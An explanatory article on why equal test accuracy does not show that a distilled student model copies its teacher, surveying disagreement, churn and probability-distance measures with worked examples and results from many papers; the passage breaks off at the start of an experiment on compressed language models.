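# Comparing Distilled Models with Their Teachers: Why Accuracy Is Not Enough

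## Teachers, students and what a test score records

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a model that is cheaper to run. The teacher may be a very large network or an ensemble (several networks that pool their predictions), and either can cost too much to run for millions of users. Distillation is now routine for language models. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model together with six smaller models distilled from it.

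People normally judge a student by running it on test examples it never saw in training and counting the right answers. A teacher might get 90% and its student 89%. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) uses the term "retention assumption" for inferring from such close scores that the student has kept nearly everything the teacher could do. Wang objects to this inference on logical grounds, because two models can reach the same score while assigning different probabilities and failing on different inputs.

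### From an input to a top answer

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For each input the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ is its probability. T is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary use. The class with the highest probability is the model's top answer.

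A classifier with three classes, BMW, garbage truck and carrot, might give a photograph of a BMW the logits 4, 1 and −1. At T = 1 the softmax turns these into probabilities of 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At T = 4 the same logits give about 57%, 27% and 16%. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities but never changes their order, so the top answer remains BMW. The numbers are invented, but the classes come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The paper points out that a good model will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that this mistake is still many times more probable than mistaking it for a carrot, and that the ratio between such small probabilities carries information about how the model generalises.

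At each position in a test text, a language model solves a separate classification problem, with its own logits, probabilities and top answer. The input is the text so far, and the classes are the tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) that could come next. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) trains a small language model, Nano-GPT, on Shakespeare, and this model chooses among 65 characters at every position. When a model writes its own text, each token it picks becomes part of the next input, so a small difference between two models can grow. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) therefore compares student and teacher on complete generated responses.

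### The distillation loss

Ordinary training uses only the true label of each example. Distillation adds the teacher's probabilities as a second target. With y for the label, t for the teacher's probabilities and s for the student's, the loss that training tries to make small is

loss = (1 − α) · H(y, s) + α · KL(t ‖ s)

H(y, s) is the cross-entropy with the label. When there is a single correct class, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives that class, so it is zero when that probability is 100% and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

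KL(t ‖ s), the Kullback-Leibler divergence from teacher to student, is the sum over all classes of tᵢ · log(tᵢ / sᵢ). It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The sum weights each class by the teacher's probability for it, so swapping the two models generally gives a different value. Many papers, including Hinton and colleagues', use a cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities instead. The two expressions differ by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so the student learns the same thing from either.

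In the BMW example, a teacher gives 94.7% to BMW, 4.7% to garbage truck and 0.6% to carrot. One student gives 80%, 5% and 15% to the same classes, and another gives 80%, 19% and 1%. The label term is 0.223 for both students because it depends only on the 80%. Only the KL term, which compares each student with the teacher, distinguishes them: it is 0.136 for the first student and 0.091 for the second (in natural logarithms).

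The number α is the teacher weight. At α = 0 the student learns from labels alone, and at α = 1 from the teacher alone. Mason-Williams and colleagues use 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, while Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels than on the teacher. Some papers define α the other way round. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) uses it as the weight on the labels, so the α = 0 of its main experiments is a teacher weight of 1 here.

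A confident teacher gives nearly all its probability to one class, and the probabilities it gives the others are too small to influence training much. Hinton and colleagues describe one handwritten 2 to which a model might give a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and another 2 for which these probabilities are reversed. Such probabilities show which 2s look like which other digits, but at a temperature of T = 1 they barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the temperature of both models during training, in the KL term only, and set the student back to T = 1 afterwards. At very high temperatures, if each model's logits average zero on every input, this amounts to matching the student's logits to the teacher's.

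Raising T also shrinks the KL term's gradient, roughly as 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply the term by T² to restore its balance with the label loss. Mason-Williams and colleagues leave that factor out, which makes no difference at their default of T = 1.

### Students of the same size

A student doesn't have to be smaller than its teacher. In self-distillation, the two have the same architecture, so the student would reproduce the teacher exactly if it had the teacher's weights. Self-distillation doesn't save compute. It is mostly useful for experiments, because any gap between student and teacher that remains after training cannot come from a lack of capacity in the student.

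The cause of a gap between teacher and student is harder to identify when the student is smaller. Mason-Williams and colleagues also distilled a ResNet-50, a standard image network, into the shallower ResNet-18, and Nano-GPT into a version with half its internal width. From the outputs alone, we can't determine whether such a student differs from its teacher because it is too small to represent the same function or because training failed to find a close match that did exist.

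### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the model's top answer matches the true label. It reduces each list of probabilities the model outputs to a single mark, right or wrong.

A test score doesn't show which inputs the model got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 teacher that scored 60.5% on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Its self-distilled students, at a teacher weight of 0.9, also averaged 60.5%, but their top answers differed from the teacher's on 15.1% of the test images. This disagreement can't be inferred from the two scores, which would also be equal if the students and teacher had agreed on every image.

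Older results show the same thing for students that are not neural networks. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik built decision trees to imitate trained networks. On a heart-disease data set, the network scored 84.5% and the tree 81.8%, and they gave the same answer on 94.1% of the test cases. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 90.6% to 87.6%, but the tree and the network agreed on only 85.7% of cases. Someone comparing only accuracy would have rated the two trees as equally good copies.

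Accuracy also doesn't record which wrong answer a model gave or how it spread its probability across the classes. If the teacher labels a BMW as a garbage truck and the student labels it as a carrot, both are marked wrong, although their errors have little in common. A student that gives the right class a probability of 51% scores as well as one that gives it 99%. Test loss, the average of minus the log of the probability on the true label, recovers some of this information, but it still uses the probability of only one class per input.

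### Fidelity and generalisation

Stanton and colleagues distinguish fidelity from generalisation, which a test score tends to conflate. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, whether or not they are correct. Generalisation is how well the student predicts new data from the same source as its training data. Accuracy measures generalisation and requires true labels. Fidelity can be measured without labels by running both models on the same set of inputs.

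A student can be accurate without copying its teacher closely. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained students built identically to their teachers and found that the students clearly outperformed them on image and language tasks. Stanton and colleagues observe that a student can do this only if it copies its teacher imperfectly, since a perfect copy would repeat all the teacher's mistakes. Hinton and colleagues had already noticed a mild form of this effect. Their small models typically could not match the teacher exactly, and erring towards the correct answer helped.

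*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the student imitates its teacher well but performs poorly. Hara and Hino analyse a mathematical model of a true rule, a teacher and a student, each a simple network with one hidden layer. The true rule depends on a factor that the teacher cannot represent, and a single number sets how strong that factor is. The student trains only on the teacher's outputs. The imitation error is half the mean squared difference between teacher and student, and the true error is the same quantity between the true rule and the student. Hara and Hino prove that strengthening the missing factor raises the true error but leaves the imitation error unchanged. The imitation error stays the same almost directly because of the set-up, since the factor never reaches the student. The result is still a fair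 warning against watching only the imitation error during training, because it would look just as low with a bad teacher as with a good one.

Whether fidelity matters depends on what the student is for. A company that only wants to read handwritten digits accurately can ignore it. Fidelity matters more to a company that has spent months testing how reliable a teacher's confidence scores are, or how well it performs on corrupted inputs, and now wants to replace the teacher with the student. That company is relying on those findings to hold for the student, and equal accuracy gives it little reason to think they do.

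### From copying models to measuring the copy

Craven and Shavlik already reported fidelity in its own column beside accuracy, as the percentage of test examples on which tree and network agree. They wanted to make networks understandable, so an accurate tree that did not match the network would have been no use to them. Later work on compression aimed for performance instead. In *Model Compression* (2006), Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil compressed ensembles with thousands of simple components into single small networks that performed as well as the ensembles or better.

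Hinton and colleagues credited this work and added temperature and the name "distillation". In their experiment on the MNIST handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against that class, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, so it must have learned something about 3s from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. This is good evidence that a teacher's outputs convey more than labels do. But the results are all error counts, which don't show how many of the student's 74 errors were also among the teacher's 67.

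Stanton and colleagues took up that question in 2021 and measured agreement and KL divergence separately from accuracy. They found that even a student with the same architecture as its teacher could give the same top answer as the teacher on fewer than 80% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. In a 2025 paper revised in 2026, Mason-Williams and colleagues used four measures together on more than 4,000 trained models. They also trained control models without any information from the teacher, to see how much similarity would arise anyway.

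All four are functional measures in the terms of Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, meaning that they compare what two models put out and not the activations of their inner layers:

- Prediction disagreement is the share of inputs on which the two models give different top answers.
- Activation distance is the average Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the two models' output probabilities, and despite its name it makes no use of hidden activations.
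- Jensen-Shannon divergence is a symmetric relative of KL divergence that measures how far each model's probabilities lie from the average of the two.
- Rank disagreement is the share of positions that differ when each model lists all the classes from most to least probable.

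## How equally accurate models can disagree

Prediction disagreement, the simplest of the four measures, is the fraction of inputs on which the two models' top answers differ. Agreement is one minus this fraction. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that other names for disagreement include churn and jitter.

### One hundred inputs

Suppose models A and B each classify 100 inputs and get 90 right. Each input then belongs to one of the groups in the first five rows below. The four columns are invented cases in which both models get 90 right.

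| | Same errors, same answers | Same errors, different answers | Some errors shared | No errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90 | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| Only A right | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Only B right | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| **Disagreement** | 0% | 10% | 13% | 20% |

The two models disagree on inputs that only one of them got right and on inputs where they gave different wrong answers. With only two classes, each input has only one possible wrong answer, so the row for different wrong answers is always zero.

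### Gains and losses

Now suppose a company replaces A with B. It gains the inputs that only B gets right and loses the inputs that only A gets right. Each model's accuracy is the share that both get right plus the share that it alone gets right, so subtracting one accuracy from the other removes the common part:

accuracy of B − accuracy of A = gains − losses

disagreement = gains + losses + different wrong answers

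Gains and losses therefore cancel out in the accuracy difference, but both count toward the disagreement. In the third column, six gains and six losses leave accuracy unchanged, yet the models disagree on 13 inputs. Twelve of these are the gains and losses, and on the other, both models are wrong but give different answers.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that gained and lost correct answers largely offset each other in language models compressed by quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. They applied six quantisation schemes to models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original models', but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only the mildest scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, produced a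 negligible number of flips. When they instead removed layers from a Llama 2 model, or pruned its weights, the number of flips rose steadily while accuracy changed little. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the multiple-choice totals by a further 20% to 40%.

For gains to match losses, wrong answers must change at a higher rate than right ones. A model that is mostly right has more right answers to lose, and on a question with four options, a wrong answer that changes at random has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the largest Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A small disturbance overturns narrow margins first, so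 wrong answers change more readily. Under one 4-bit scheme, 13.2% of that model's wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones. The wrong answers that changed also became right somewhat more often than chance would predict.

These models are old, and a quantised model is more closely related to its original than a student is to its teacher, because it starts from the original's weights. But the explanation depends only on a model's errors tending to have narrow margins, which is probably true of many teachers too.

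### The range that two error rates allow

Gains plus losses can't be smaller than the difference between them, so disagreement is at least the difference between the two error rates. There is also a ceiling. Two models that are both right give the same answer, so every disagreement falls on an input that at least one of them got wrong. The share of such inputs can't exceed the sum of the error rates, a bound that Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. Writing a and b for the two error rates:

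|a − b| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(a + b, 1)

Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, give the example of a company that updates a 90% accurate model to a 91% accurate one. The update could change as few as 1% of the predictions, if the new model only corrects errors, or as many as 19%, if the two models share no errors.

The range of possible disagreement narrows as models become more accurate. Two models with 99% accuracy can differ on at most 2% of inputs, while two with 60% accuracy can differ on as many as 80%. This makes raw agreement an unreliable measure of copying, as Stanton and colleagues illustrate with three independently trained models that score 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third have error rates of 45% and 5%, so they disagree on at least 40% of inputs and agree on at most 60%. The second and third have error rates of 25%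 and 5%, so they disagree on at most 30% and agree on at least 70%. Judged by raw agreement, the 75% model would therefore look like a better copy of the 95% model than the 55% model would, although neither learned from it.

### Correcting for accuracy

One remedy is to divide disagreement by the error rate of one of the models, but the result then depends on which model supplies the error rate. Min-max normalised disagreement, which Klabunde and colleagues also describe, avoids this by placing the observed value within the range that the error rates allow:

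normalised disagreement = (observed − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A value of 0 means the models disagree as little as their error rates permit, so they agree perfectly only when those rates are equal. A value of 1 means they disagree as much as possible.

Mason-Williams and colleagues provide two cases for this calculation, both using TinyImageNet and a ResNet-50 teacher with an error rate of 0.395. In the first, the comparison models are other ResNet-50s, trained on the labels alone from the teacher's initialisation. They also had an error rate of 0.395 and disagreed with the teacher on 0.153 of the images. The possible range is 0 to 0.790, so the normalised value is 0.153 / 0.790, or about 0.19. In the second, a smaller ResNet-18 student had an error rate of 0.496 and disagreed with the teacher on 0.497 of the images. The possible range is 0.101 to 0.891, so the normalised value is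 (0.497 − 0.101) / 0.790, or about 0.50.

Because the ResNet-18 is less accurate than the teacher, it must disagree with it on at least 10.1% of the images, but the observed disagreement is 49.7%. Even after normalisation, its disagreement is more than two and a half times as high as for the ResNet-50s. Most of the extra disagreement comes from failing on different images or giving different wrong answers, neither of which is required by the drop in accuracy.

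The normalised value also has a weakness, which is that it shows where a result falls in the possible range but not which values in that range are likely. Suppose two models each have 90% accuracy and their errors are independent. On average, out of 100 inputs, they are both right on 81 and disagree on 18 or 19, which gives a normalised value of at least 0.90. Two independent models with 50% accuracy disagree on between 50 and 75 inputs out of 100, which gives a normalised value of 0.50 to 0.75. A normalised value of 0.6 may therefore be close to what independent errors would produce or far below it, depending on the models' accuracy.

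### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, a statistic designed for comparing human raters, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model predicts each class. This does little to correct for the agreement that arises because both models are accurate. If two models spread their predictions evenly over the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, the expected chance agreement is only 0.5%, so kappa is almost the same as raw agreement.

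A more suitable baseline is a pair of models that have the observed accuracies but make their errors independently. Geirhos and colleagues used this baseline in 2020 for a measure called error consistency, which they designed to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out how it works. The observed overlap is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected overlap is the product of the two accuracies plus the product of the two error rates. Error consistency is the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

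error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For two models with 90% accuracy, the expected overlap is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. In the case above with some shared errors, the observed overlap is 0.88, so error consistency is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same inputs.

Goel and colleagues object that the measure treats two different wrong answers as a match and ignores probabilities. Their own measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), uses the same formula but calculates observed and expected agreement from the models' probabilities. For each multiple-choice question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The observed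 agreement is the average of these sums over all questions. The expected agreement is calculated for two independent models that each give the right option the same average probability as the real model they stand in for, and divide the rest evenly among the wrong options.

CAPA also works with top answers alone, if each is given a probability of 1. The next table includes CAPA values calculated this way for the four invented cases, assuming every question has four options. Higher values of error consistency and CAPA mean more similar models.

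| | Same errors, same answers | Same errors, different answers | Some errors shared | No errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0% | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| Min-max normalised | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Error consistency | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| CAPA, top answers only | 1 | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.07 |

The second column supports the objection to error consistency, because models that disagree on a tenth of the inputs get a perfect score. CAPA has a different drawback for studying distillation, which appears when it is calculated from real probabilities. Suppose a teacher gives 60% to one of two options on every question and is right 60% of the time, and a student copies it perfectly. Their observed agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The average probability on the right option is also 0.52, which makes the expected agreement 0.5008, so CAPA is about 0.04. A perfect copy of an unsure teacher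 therefore scores almost the same as an unrelated model. Goel and colleagues built CAPA to study whether language models make the same mistakes when one of them grades or trains another, and it suits that purpose better than measuring fidelity.

All of these corrections except Cohen's kappa need labels to measure each model's accuracy, whereas raw disagreement can be computed without them.

### Retraining the same model

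Two models can disagree a good deal even when they differ only by chance. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 five times on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was about 91.7% every time, but pairs of the networks disagreed on an average of about 8.0% of the test images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues call this disagreement "churn", a term engineers also use for the predictions that change when a company updates a model.

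They then removed the sources of randomness one at a time. Starting every run from the same initial weights cut churn to 5.7%. Fixing only the order of the training images barely reduced it, to 7.9%. Fixing both eliminated churn on ordinary processors, but on graphics processors, which most people use for training, 3.7% remained. Graphics processors don't always do arithmetic in the same order, and the networks' weights diverged within 100 training steps. Churn was higher among images the networks got wrong, but it also affected images they got right.

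Retraining gives a sample of what a training procedure typically produces. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, look instead at every model of a given kind that is nearly as accurate as the best one. They use "predictive multiplicity" for the existence of such models with conflicting predictions, and they measure it in two ways:

- Discrepancy is the largest disagreement between the best model and any single competitor.
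- Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competitor contradicts the best model.

The smallest example has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square, with positive labels at two opposite corners and negative labels at the other two. A classifier that divides the points with a straight line can get at most 75 right, and there are four ways to do so, each misclassifying a different corner. Any two of these classifiers differ on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%, which equals the sum of their error rates. Ambiguity is 100% because the four classifiers disagree on every point.

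Marx and colleagues also applied the two measures to the COMPAS data, which the news organisation ProPublica published and researchers use to study predictions of whether defendants will reoffend. A model 1% less accurate than the best one contradicted it for more than 17% of the people. For 44% of the people, at least one model within that margin contradicted the best one. These are worst cases, because Marx and colleagues searched for the models that conflicted most with the best one, and they counted conflicts on the training data. Retraining a model once would probably change fewer predictions.

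More recently, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained groups of 50 networks on medical images, one group for each combination of data set and architecture. Within a group, only the initial weights of the last layer varied. In the main experiments, a statistical test found no significant differences in accuracy within any group, except for two networks in one group. Yet at least one network disagreed with the others on between 1.2% of images, for blood cells, and 50%, for breast ultrasounds. These figures count an image even if only one of the 50 networks disagreed, so two typical networks must disagree less often. Accuracies in one ultrasound group also varied by up to 16%, and if the test found no significant difference even there, it had too few images to establish that the networks were equally good.

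### Does disagreement equal error?

The 8.0% churn in the CIFAR-10 experiment is close to the networks' 8.3% error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal noticed the same near-equality in 2020 for models trained on separate data sets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that it largely holds even when both networks train on the same data and only the random seed differs. This is surprising because the disagreement rate of two equally accurate networks could be anywhere from zero to twice their error rate. If the pattern were reliable, one could estimate a model's error without labels by training it twice and counting disagreements.

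Jiang and colleagues prove that the equality holds on average if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated. Calibration here concerns the runs' top answers. If 80% of the runs choose class 0 on some group of inputs, then class 0 should be correct for 80% of the inputs in that group. The proof for two classes takes only a few steps:

1. Take all inputs on which a share q of the runs answer 0 and the rest answer 1.
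2. Two runs picked at random disagree if the first answers 0 and the second 1, or the reverse. The probability of this is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
3. By calibration, the true label is 0 for a share q of these inputs, and on those a random run is wrong with probability 1 − q. On the remaining inputs it is wrong with probability q.
4. The expected error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, the same as the expected disagreement.

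At q = 0.8, the error rate and the disagreement rate are both 0.32. The true label behaves like the prediction of one more run, so a network differs from the label as often as it differs from another network. The two rates need not be equal on any particular input, since on some inputs all the runs make the same mistake and on others they disagree more often than they err.

Jiang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When both the data and the initial weights differed, the networks had an average error of 0.336 and a disagreement of 0.348. When only the order of the data differed, the error was 0.335 and the disagreement 0.302. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed the ensemble's calibration error.

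The condition is hard to check in practice. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that measuring calibration on new data requires labels, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. They also found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, so the estimate may fail when it would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge they can't predict when calibration will hold.

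Mason-Williams and colleagues' independent networks provide another test of the claim. Each has the same initialisation as its teacher but was trained on the data in a different order, which is one of the conditions Jiang and colleagues studied. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the error was 0.048 and the disagreement 0.045, which fits the claim well. On TinyImageNet, the error was 0.395, about 2.6 times the disagreement of 0.153. If these averages are representative, the calibration error there must be at least 0.24. The networks must also have given the same wrong answer as the teacher on at least 24% of the images, since they were wrong on 39.5% and disagreed with the teacher on only 15.3%.

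The shared initialisation may explain some of this, given how much it reduced churn in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiment, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. In Jiang and colleagues' harder tests, with errors of 0.5 to 0.6, the error of networks that shared an initialisation was typically within about 1.3 times their disagreement. So we can't infer from the error rate alone how often a student would disagree with its teacher if it had learned nothing from the teacher.

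There is also a mathematical reason why inaccurate models can agree closely. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, study models that predict a number, and measure disagreement as the average squared difference between two predictions. With squared error as well, they use the identity

disagreement = 2 × (error of A + error of B − 2 × error of their average)

If the true value is 10 and both models predict 4, each has a squared error of 36, and so does their average. The disagreement is 0. If A predicts 4 and B predicts 16, each still has a squared error of 36, but their average is exactly right and the disagreement is 144. Disagreement thus depends on how much averaging the two predictions would reduce the error, and averaging does not help when both models make the same errors.

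Eaton and colleagues apply this to neural networks by noting that the average of two networks of the same size is a network of twice that size. If doubling the size barely reduces the error, averaging can't help much either, so two independently trained networks must nearly agree, even if their errors are large. The proof assumes that training finds a nearly optimal network of each size. It applies to numerical predictions, so it doesn't show how often two classifiers will choose different classes.

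## Activation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Activation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence compare the two models' full lists of probabilities. They therefore reflect differences in confidence and in the probabilities of lower-ranked classes, which prediction disagreement misses because it compares only the top answers.

Suppose a teacher and two students give these probabilities for the same input:

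| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Student A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Student B | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Student A nearly reproduces the teacher's probabilities, but its top answer is class 2 instead of class 1. Student B has the same top answer as the teacher but assigns it a far higher probability than the teacher does.

### Activation distance

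Activation distance treats each list of probabilities as a point in space and takes the straight-line distance between the two points. With t for the teacher's probabilities and s for the student's, the distance on one input is

activation distance = √( Σᵢ (tᵢ − sᵢ)² )

and the reported figure is the average over all test inputs. For student A, the differences are 0.05, −0.05 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.005, and the square root of that is 0.071. For student B, the differences are −0.47, 0.43 and 0.04, the squares add up to 0.407, and the distance is 0.638.

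The distance is the same in both directions and is 0 only when the two lists are identical. Its maximum is √2 (about 1.414), which it reaches when each model gives 100% probability to a different class.

Activation distance uses only the models' output probabilities, not their hidden activations, despite its name. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the hidden activations but not the network's outputs, so the activation distance between the original and reordered networks is 0.

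Published values also differ in scale. Klabunde and colleagues halve the distance, which lowers its maximum to about 0.707, while Mason-Williams and colleagues don't. Other researchers have applied a similar formula to logits. The distance then has no upper limit, and adding 1 to every logit of one model changes it even though that model's probabilities stay the same.

### Total variation

Total variation adds up the absolute differences and halves the result:

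total variation = ½ Σᵢ |tᵢ − sᵢ|

The sum is halved because both lists add up to 1, so any probability that some classes lose is gained by others and would otherwise be counted twice. Total variation is therefore the amount of probability that must be moved between classes to turn one list into the other. It is symmetric and ranges from 0 to 1. Its value is 0.05 for student A and 0.47 for student B.

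Total variation can also be read as a rate of disagreement. It is the probability that two models' answers differ when each model samples an answer from its own probabilities and the draws are coordinated to match as often as possible.

### From KL divergence to Jensen-Shannon divergence

KL divergence, the teacher term in the distillation loss, is the sum of tᵢ · ln(tᵢ / sᵢ) over all classes. For student B, the three classes contribute −0.331, 1.401 and 0.080, for a total of 1.150. The largest term comes from class 2, to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.45 and the student only 0.02. The divergence from student to teacher is 0.564, because the log ratio for class 2 is now weighted by 0.02 instead of 0.45.

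KL divergence has no upper limit. If student B lowered its probability for class 2 to 0.0002 and moved the difference to class 1, the KL divergence from the teacher would rise from 1.15 to 3.21, while total variation would rise only from 0.47 to 0.49. If student B gave class 2 zero probability, the KL divergence would be infinite.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both the asymmetry and the infinities by comparing each model with the average of the two:

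1. Average the two lists class by class: mᵢ = (tᵢ + sᵢ) / 2. For student B, this gives 0.735, 0.235 and 0.03.
2. Calculate the KL divergence from each model to the average. This is 0.125 for the teacher and 0.209 for the student.
3. Take the mean of the two values, which is 0.167.

For student A, the same steps give 0.0013.

Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to ln 2, which is about 0.693 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The average mᵢ from the first step is at least half of tᵢ and at least half of sᵢ, so no ratio in the second step can exceed 2 and no logarithm can exceed ln 2. Neither KL divergence can therefore exceed ln 2, and neither can their mean. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1 bit. The divergence reaches its maximum whenever no class has nonzero probability under both models.

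| | Range | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer | | changed | kept |
| Activation distance | 0 to 1.414 | 0.071 | 0.638 |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| KL, teacher to student | 0 to ∞ | 0.0053 | 1.150 |
| KL, student to teacher | 0 to ∞ | 0.0053 | 0.564 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 to 0.693 | 0.0013 | 0.167 |

### What each measure weights most

Total variation counts every percentage point of moved probability equally. Activation distance squares the differences first, so a large change in one or two classes counts for more than the same amount spread over many. As an extreme example, suppose there are 200 classes, and one model divides its probability evenly over the first hundred while the other does so over the second hundred. The two distributions don't overlap, so total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence are both at their maximum. But each of the 200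 differences is only 0.01, so the activation distance is 0.141, a tenth of its maximum.

Jensen-Shannon divergence gives extra weight to changes in small probabilities, because it depends on ratios. A third student with probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 moves 0.05 from one class to another, as student A does, so it has the same total variation and activation distance. The third student's Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.0050, nearly four times student A's, because it doubles the teacher's probability for class 3. Unlike student A, it keeps the teacher's top answer.

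### Small distances and changed answers

Student A is much closer to the teacher than student B by every measure in the table, but only student A gives a different answer from the teacher. A student's distance from the teacher therefore doesn't reliably show whether their answers match.

The same thing happens in averages over real test sets. Mason-Williams and colleagues distilled a ResNet-50 into ResNet-18 students on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at a teacher weight of 0.9. When they raised the training temperature from 1 to 2, the students' average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the teacher fell from 0.106 to 0.081, and activation distance fell slightly, from 0.226 to 0.221. But prediction disagreement rose from 23.5% to 26.4%. ResNet-18s trained on the labels alone also disagreed with the teacher on 26.4% of the images, although their Jensen-Shannon divergence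 was much higher, at 0.260. Whether the higher temperature produced better copies therefore depends on whether the students are judged by their divergence from the teacher or by their answers.

Surrogate churn, proposed by Bhojanapalli and colleagues and described in a survey by Klabunde and colleagues, connects the two views. It divides each model's probabilities by that model's highest probability, raises the results to some power, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the models. With a power of 1, student A scores 0.10 and student B scores 0.48. With a power of 10, the order reverses, and A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.17. As the power grows, the scores approach 1 for A and 0 for B, which are their values for prediction disagreement.

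### How far probabilities must move to change an answer

The top answer can't change unless enough probability moves. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that total variation must be at least half the gap between the teacher's top two classes. Suppose the teacher's top class is i and the student's is j:

1. The student gives j at least as much probability as i, so sⱼ − sᵢ is zero or more.
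2. Adding this to the teacher's gap, tᵢ − tⱼ, can't make the gap smaller. After rearranging, tᵢ − tⱼ ≤ (tᵢ − sᵢ) + (sⱼ − tⱼ).
3. The first bracket is what class i loses and the second is what class j gains. All the losses together equal the total variation, and so do all the gains, so neither bracket can be larger than the total variation.
4. The gap between i and j is therefore at most twice the total variation. The gap between the teacher's top two classes is no larger than that one, so the same limit applies to it.

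In the example, the teacher's top two classes are 0.05 apart, so a student's total variation from the teacher must be at least 0.025 to change the answer. Student A's is 0.05, which is large enough to change it. If the teacher had student B's probabilities, the gap would be 0.95, and any student with a total variation below 0.475 would give the same answer as the teacher. For activation distance, the corresponding minimum is the gap divided by √2, by a similar argument.

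A total variation above the minimum needed to change the answer does not guarantee that the answer changes. Student B's total variation is almost nineteen times that minimum, but its answer stays the same because probability moved towards the class that was already most probable.

### Changed tokens in compressed language models

Felicio then measured how often top answers actually change for a given total variation. The experiment used 802 altered copies of 19 open language models. Most were compressed by quantisation, pruning or removing layers, and some were disturbed with random noise. At each position, the original and the copy received the same preceding text and predicted the next token. Felicio compared the average total variation with the share of positions at which the top token changed.

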